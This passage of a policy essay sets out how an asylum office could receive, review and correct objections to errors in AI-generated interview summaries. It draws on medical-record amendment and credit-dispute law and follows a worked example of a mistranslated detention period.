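| If the objection fails | A statement of disagreement accompanies later disclosures | A short statement of dispute, or a summary of it, appears in later reports | The decision stands, though the court of appeals can correct material errors |

Hanauer, Preib and colleagues (2014), in *Patient-initiated electronic health record amendment requests*, studied how the procedure for amending medical records worked at the University of Michigan's hospitals and clinics. They analysed 205 forms from March 2006 to December 2012, which contained 818 requests. Clinicians approved about half of the requests, including 58.6% of those to add missing information, 49.7% of those to correct wrong information, and 27.8% of those to remove valid information. One patient noticed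 that her record said "fibrocystic breast cancer" instead of "fibrocystic breast disease" and had it corrected.

These figures show that patients can find errors that the professionals missed, but not how many requests deserved approval, because the clinicians responsible for the disputed entries decided the requests themselves.

The credit procedure has stricter deadlines and a worse reputation. The National Consumer Law Center's 2009 report *Automated Injustice* accuses credit bureaus of "parroting" the answers of the companies that supplied the disputed data. It blames the bureaus' incentives, because those companies pay the bureaus and consumers do not. One bureau had cut its contractor's pay to $0.57 per dispute letter. On a consumer law blog, Jeff Sovern quotes testimony that the staff who handled disputes for Equifax had no way to forward a consumer's documents to the creditor.

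The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that supervises the credit bureaus, made a similar accusation when it sued Experian in January 2025. It alleged that Experian routinely just sent disputes to the supplier and adopted the reply, even when it had evidence that the supplier was unreliable (CFPB, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, 2025). Experian denies wrongdoing, and the case was still in progress in early 2026.

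ProPublica (2026) reports that TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes about 38 million items in 2021. If each worked 2,000 hours that year, they had about 32 seconds per item, unless software resolved many of the disputes. TransUnion says it has since added staff.

An asylum office could fail in the same way. It could forward the man's objection to the official who signed the summary, get the reply "summary correct", and send the man a letter well before the deadline, all without anyone playing the recording.

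### Receiving an objection

The office first has to decide what people can object to. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of responses to an Australian discussion paper on AI ethics, lists this among the policy questions to settle before designing a process. People should be able to object to omissions from records. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* recommends that people be able to present relevant factors that an automated process did not consider. An applicant should likewise be able to object that the summary left out her cousin's arrest, even if every sentence in it is true.

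Anyone should be able to report a possible error, including a relative, an interpreter or an advice charity. But the office should disclose the file only to the applicant and people he has authorised. This lets it act on a tip without revealing anything about him.

Credit bureaus show the danger of filtering out third parties too aggressively. The bureaus say credit repair firms, which charge customers to challenge negative entries, file many illegitimate complaints. But the CFPB and a House subcommittee found that the bureaus' filters also dismissed legitimate complaints, according to ProPublica. Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant, tried four times to get TransUnion to remove a $240,000 debt that belonged to her ex-husband. The fourth time, TransUnion sent her a postcard saying it believed she had not sent the request. An asylum office that doubts who wrote a letter can phone the applicant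 to check.

A charity may also notice the same mistake in several clients' files. An expert interviewed for *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of public-sector AI, considered collective challenges a more effective way to contest patterns of decisions. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. An office can try a limited version without new legislation by letting a charity submit all the affected files in one objection, with each client's permission.

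People who object often need help. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes. They showed participants a fictional letter from the city that accused them of illegal holiday rentals, mentioned the use of AI and gave them six weeks to object by phone. Participants wanted to talk to officials to make sense of the information, and wanted support from both the authority and others in the same position.

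The accusation was hypothetical, and many participants had a background in law, engineering or computer science. Asylum applicants may have different needs but are unlikely to need less help. In *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, a survey about online health records, language was one of two characteristics in the final model of willingness to act on an error.

The office should accept objections by phone, in writing or in person, and provide a free interpreter. Michigan Medicine's *Patient Request for Amendment to the Medical Record* (2024) asks patients to write exactly what the entry should say and to name people who received or relied on the old version. Both details are useful, but staff should be able to write them down for the applicant. Applicants should not have to know when the disputed passage occurs in the recording.

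The office should not set a deadline for objecting. The GDPR sets none, and American patients can request an amendment for as long as the provider keeps the record. The office can still encourage early objections by sending applicants the transcript and summary before it decides. If an objection is too vague to investigate, the office can borrow a rule from credit law. A credit bureau that rejects a dispute as frivolous must give its reasons within five business days and identify what information it needs.

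On 5 May, the man phones with an interpreter and says, "I told them two weeks, not two days." The official reads this back to him and sends a confirmation in Spanish. It gives the date by which he will get an answer, the contact details of free legal advisers, and a warning that his objection does not extend the appeal deadline.

### Marking the passage and securing the evidence

The official marks the sentence about the detention as disputed and blocks its use while the office checks it. Marking the whole summary would be simpler, but it would keep colleagues from using the parts that nobody disputes. The mark needs to appear in every copy, including any text that staff give to another AI tool. Otherwise, a second summary could repeat "two days" without the mark.

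The office must also decide what happens to the refusal during the check.

| Option | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend every decision when someone objects | Nobody suffers because of an unchecked sentence | People may object just to cause delay |
| Suspend decisions that rely on the disputed passage | Protects people when the passage matters | An official must quickly judge whether it does |
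| Suspend nothing until someone proves an error | Causes the least delay | The office may enforce a decision based on a false sentence |

The middle option is best, provided that the office suspends the decision when there is doubt. The refusal issued to the man quotes the disputed detention, so the official suspends any steps to remove him from the country. A short deadline for the comparison limits the delay if the objection proves wrong.

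The same day, the official stops the routine deletion of the recording, transcript, first AI draft, edit history and log. She stores read-only copies and asks the vendor to preserve any logs it holds. If she waited for a reviewer to open the case, automatic deletion could destroy the evidence first.

If an asylum office's software cannot mark individual sentences, save its first draft or list who received a copy, staff will have to do these things by hand. *Challenging the Machine* recommends planning for contestation as soon as an agency considers using an automated system. The office could require these features in its contract and test them with an invented objection before using the software on real cases.

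### Comparing the summary with the recording

The person who checks the summary should not be the official who signed it. The University of Michigan's hospital consulted the clinicians responsible for the disputed entry, and a patient who disagreed with them could appeal to the director of privacy, who could then consult the same clinicians again. Federal medical privacy rules require an uninvolved health professional to review certain refusals to let patients see their records, but not refusals to amend them.

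*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) suggests that companies set up structurally separate appeal units, with an outside body for escalation, and guarantee reviewers access to the information they need. An authority can do the same. A small office that cannot afford a separate unit might exchange reviewers with another region. Either way, the reviewer needs the recording and the relevant language skills.

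In the man's case, the reviewer is a Spanish speaker from another team. The intake official gives her the time of the passage but does not tell her what the summary says. On 11 May she listens, writes down "*dos semanas*", and only then opens the other documents. The transcript has "two weeks", but the first AI draft of the summary has "two days". The software therefore made the mistake, and the official who signed the summary missed it.

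Reviewing a disputed assessment usually requires input from the person who wrote it. In the Michigan study, a patient asked a clinician to remove the statement that her "social life is absolutely chaotic". The clinician refused to make the changes she requested, partly because some did not reflect the clinician's judgment, but was willing to record the patient's views as the patient's. No recording could settle that disagreement. A separate reviewer can still check the facts behind such a statement and ask the author to explain it.

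The man should also be able to hear the passage himself. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that people need evidence as well as explanations to contest a decision. He examined 168 legal cases involving algorithms. Among the cases with an outcome, people succeeded in 101 of 109 when they had at least some access to evidence about the system, and in 1 of 11 when they had none.

Stewart warns that these figures almost certainly reflect which cases reach court, so they do not show that access causes success. His coding may also exaggerate the difference. In borderline cases, he counted people as having access if they could make specific, testable claims and as having none if their claims were general. The second group could therefore include people who simply had weak cases.

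He proposes letting people change a system's inputs to see whether the result changes. This suits credit scores better than records of what someone said. A 20-second audio clip would be more useful to the man.

Courts have sometimes refused access to the original record behind a transcript. In *United States v. Burton D. Linne*, a 1986 appeal, the trial court had refused to let a defendant review the court reporter's original notes and tapes. It said he could still raise alleged errors once he had the transcript. But a person who cannot hear the tape may not know what the transcript gets wrong. Nevada Courts' *Rule 10* is more flexible. It lets a party to an appeal ask for the official recording if the court needs it for a meaningful review, although the recording cannot replace the transcript.

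### When the recording is missing

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the operator of an AI system, not the person challenging its decision, should bear the burden of proof. American credit law similarly requires a credit bureau to delete or modify any disputed data it cannot verify.

Deletion works reasonably well for a debt, because borrowers seldom want it on their record. But it can still cause harm. An Arkansas man told ProPublica that he could not refinance his home after ten years of mortgage payments disappeared from his credit history. An asylum applicant may have even more to lose, because deleting the sentence about the detention would remove from the summary an event on which his claim depends.

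The American rule on missing court transcripts offers a better model. The appellant writes a statement of the evidence "from the best available means", including his own memory. The other side has 14 days to object or propose changes, and the trial court decides the final wording. An asylum office could ask the man, the interviewer and the interpreter separately what they remember, and compare their answers with the application form and any notes. The reviewer would then write down what the evidence supports.

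The office should begin this work as soon as it finds that the recording is missing. *Savage Cert Petition* (2021), filed with the US Supreme Court in a death penalty case, criticises an appeal court's ruling. According to the petition, the appeal court held that the trial court did not have to help reconstruct untranscribed proceedings until the defendant filed a declaration that he did not remember them. An applicant without a lawyer could easily lose his case over a formality like that, even though the office may already have the interpreter's notes.

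If the evidence remains balanced, who should bear the doubt depends on why the recording is missing, as discussed earlier.

### Answering and correcting

A useful answer states what the reviewer checked, what she found and what will happen next. On 12 May, the office writes to the man in Spanish:

> "We played the recording of your interview. You said that the police held you for two weeks. Our summary had this as two days, which was wrong. We have corrected it. A different official will now review the refusal. Your deadline to appeal is still 24 May."

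If the office had rejected his objection, the letter would also need to give the reasons and explain how he could challenge the answer. Under American credit law, a consumer can ask the credit bureau to describe how it checked a disputed item, and the bureau must reply within 15 days. An office that had to describe each check would find it harder to hide that nobody had listened to the recording.

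Michigan Medicine corrects records by adding a note to the original text. This preserves the history, but a hurried reader may see the old statement and miss the note. The asylum office instead shows the corrected sentence in the working file and keeps the old version behind a link that only authorised staff can open. A note beside the corrected sentence gives the date, the reason and the reviewer's name.

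Corrected errors can also return. Credit law prohibits bureaus from restoring deleted information unless the supplier certifies that it is complete and accurate, and bureaus must tell the consumer within five business days of restoring it. The CFPB alleges that Experian put deleted accounts back into people's files when a different company reported them. An error corrected in an AI summary could also return if someone asked the software for a new version. The office should lock the corrected sentence or require an official to check it again whenever the software rewrites the summary.

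When a dispute concerns an assessment, or nobody can establish the facts, the office can add the person's own account instead. Under the American medical rules, if a provider refuses a correction request, the patient can file a statement of disagreement. The provider can write a rebuttal but must give the patient a copy. The statement, or an accurate summary of it, then accompanies every later disclosure of the disputed information.

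Credit bureaus can limit such a statement to 100 words, but only if they help the consumer write it. An asylum office could offer the same help without the limit. A short statement is more likely to be read, but some people need more than 100 words to explain what happened.

### Telling recipients and reconsidering the refusal

The man's summary has gone to a clinic that is examining him for signs of torture and to the agency that arranges his accommodation. The office phones the clinic first, because a doctor who expects the effects of two days in detention may ask the wrong questions. It sends the corrected text to both on 13 May and asks them to confirm that they have changed their copies.

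The American medical rules also require a provider to make reasonable efforts to notify anyone whom the patient names, and anyone the provider knows has the information and could rely on it to the patient's detriment. A provider that hears of an amendment from another provider must amend its own records. Credit bureaus must notify past recipients only if the consumer asks, and only those who received a report within the last six months, or two years if it concerned employment. An asylum office should not adopt those limits, because a false statement can affect someone many years later.

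Correcting a record does not change a refusal that was based on it. The medical and credit procedures have the same limitation. For example, a bank that rejected a borrower because of a false debt does not have to reconsider the loan just because the credit bureau deletes the debt. When a public authority finds an error that could have influenced a decision, it should reopen the decision without waiting for the applicant to ask. The authority knows about both the error and the decision, but the applicant may not realise how they are connected.

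The office gives the corrected file to a new decision-maker, who forms a view of the claim before reading the old refusal. She then asks whether the remaining reasons would justify the same result. They would not, because both depended on the two-day detention. On 19 May, five days before the appeal deadline, the office withdraws the refusal. If it had not finished by then, the man's adviser would have filed an appeal to protect his position.

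The new official interviews him briefly on 1 June and grants him protection on 14 June. She could have refused his claim for a different reason if the evidence had supported it.

### Searching other files

One error may come from a fault that affects other summaries. The vendor updated the software on 4 January, and the office has since used it to write 1,200 summaries. Reading them all would take weeks, so a technician writes a simple program that compares every period of time in each summary with its transcript. The program flags 46 summaries, and reviewers check each against the recording. At five minutes per summary, this takes less than four hours.

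They find nine summaries with a wrong period, including the man's. The office had refused four of the nine claims, his and three others, so it reopens the other three without waiting for anyone to object. It writes to the other eight people and reports the fault to the vendor.

The search takes little work because the office knows what kind of mistake to look for, but it cannot find every error. If the transcript and the summary have the same wrong period, the program will find no difference. It also cannot detect whether a summary left out an arrest. The office should therefore also compare a random sample of records in full with the recordings.

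### Measuring whether the procedure works

None of the other eight people had objected, so if the office had judged its software by the number of objections, it would have counted one error instead of nine. The office needs several measures and a way to check what each one means.

| Measure | Calculation | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Objection rate | Objections divided by adopted records | People who never see the record cannot object |
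| Share upheld | Objections upheld, fully or partly, divided by objections decided | A dismissive reviewer lowers the figure even if the objections are right |
| Days to correction | Median and slowest 10%, from objection to correction | Leaving out unfinished cases makes the office look faster |
| Recipients notified | Recipients who received the correction divided by all recipients of the old version | An office that does not record every recipient may wrongly report 100% |

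The man's correction took seven days, and the office notified both outside recipients. The office should keep a separate count of recipients who confirm they have changed their copies, because an email can go unread.

*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) proposes a Contestability Assessment Scale, which combines more than twenty quantitative criteria. An office could use these criteria as a checklist to find missing parts of its procedure. The combined score is less useful for managing the procedure, because quick answers could offset a failure to notify recipients in the total.

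The objection rate is especially hard to interpret. The University of Michigan received one amendment form for every 500 or so requests for patient charts, and about 0.02% of its patients submitted a form. In a survey, *Assessment of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, 26 of 210 respondents (12.4%) said they had noticed an error in their online records. The studies cover different systems and people, so the figures do not show what share of errors led to a request. But the gap makes it unlikely that Michigan's rate was low simply because its records were accurate.

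Hanauer and colleagues suspect that many patients did not know how to request a change. The hospital also charged up to $1.16 per page for copies, plus a processing fee of about $23 that it could often waive for patients who asked for their own records. Requests for changes rose in the last quarter of the study, when the hospital introduced an online portal and printed visit summaries. Clinicians approved 35 of the 36 requests prompted by information patients saw there. This suggests that easier access need not lead to many baseless objections, although the portal showed mostly simple facts such as medicines and allergies, which are easier to correct than a doctor's narrative.

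People who find an error may decide that complaining is not worth the trouble. One patient in *Users' Experiences With Online Access to Electronic Health Records* called the threshold for correcting notes "far too high". In *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, some patients had errors fixed quickly, while others felt staff had ridiculed or ignored them. An asylum applicant may have stronger reasons to stay silent, such as fear that criticising the office will harm their claim.

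The share of complaints upheld may depend on regulatory pressure as well as on their merits. Experian resolved nearly 20% of the complaints it received through the CFPB in consumers' favour in 2024, but less than 1% in 2025, after the Trump administration drastically cut back the agency's work. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025. Equifax, which had just agreed to a binding order to reform its handling of disputes, had no similar decline.

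The companies blame illegitimate complaints for much of the volume, and the three bureaus may have received different mixes of complaints. Still, better credit reports alone do not easily explain such a sudden fall at Experian. These figures cover only complaints made through the CFPB, because the bureaus do not publish the results of their internal disputes. In 2026, the CFPB added three notices that consumers must click through before filing a complaint, so any fall in complaints after that may be due to the notices.

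An authority can interpret its own figures better by auditing a random sample of records. The two offices below are invented.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Records adopted in a year | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Objections | 12 | 12 |
| Objections upheld | 9 | 9 |
| Records with a serious error in a random sample of 200 | 1 | 10 |
| Estimated records with a serious error | 15 | 150 |
| Estimated share corrected after an objection | 60% | 6% |

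Both offices have an objection rate of 0.4% and uphold 75% of objections, so only the audit suggests that Office A has few errors and that Office B's objection procedure is hard to access. The estimate for Office A is rough, because one error in a sample of 200 is compatible with anything from almost none to about 80 faulty records in the whole year. Office A would need to combine several years' audits or check a larger sample before concluding that its procedure works well.

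Office B should break down the objections it receives by language and by whether the person had a lawyer. If Spanish speakers object five times as often as Tigrinya speakers, but the audit finds similar error rates in both groups' records, the objection procedure is probably harder for Tigrinya speakers to access. When the audit finds errors that people did not object to, the office can also ask them why. If most of them never saw the summary, sending it to applicants before the decision will help more than redesigning the complaint form.
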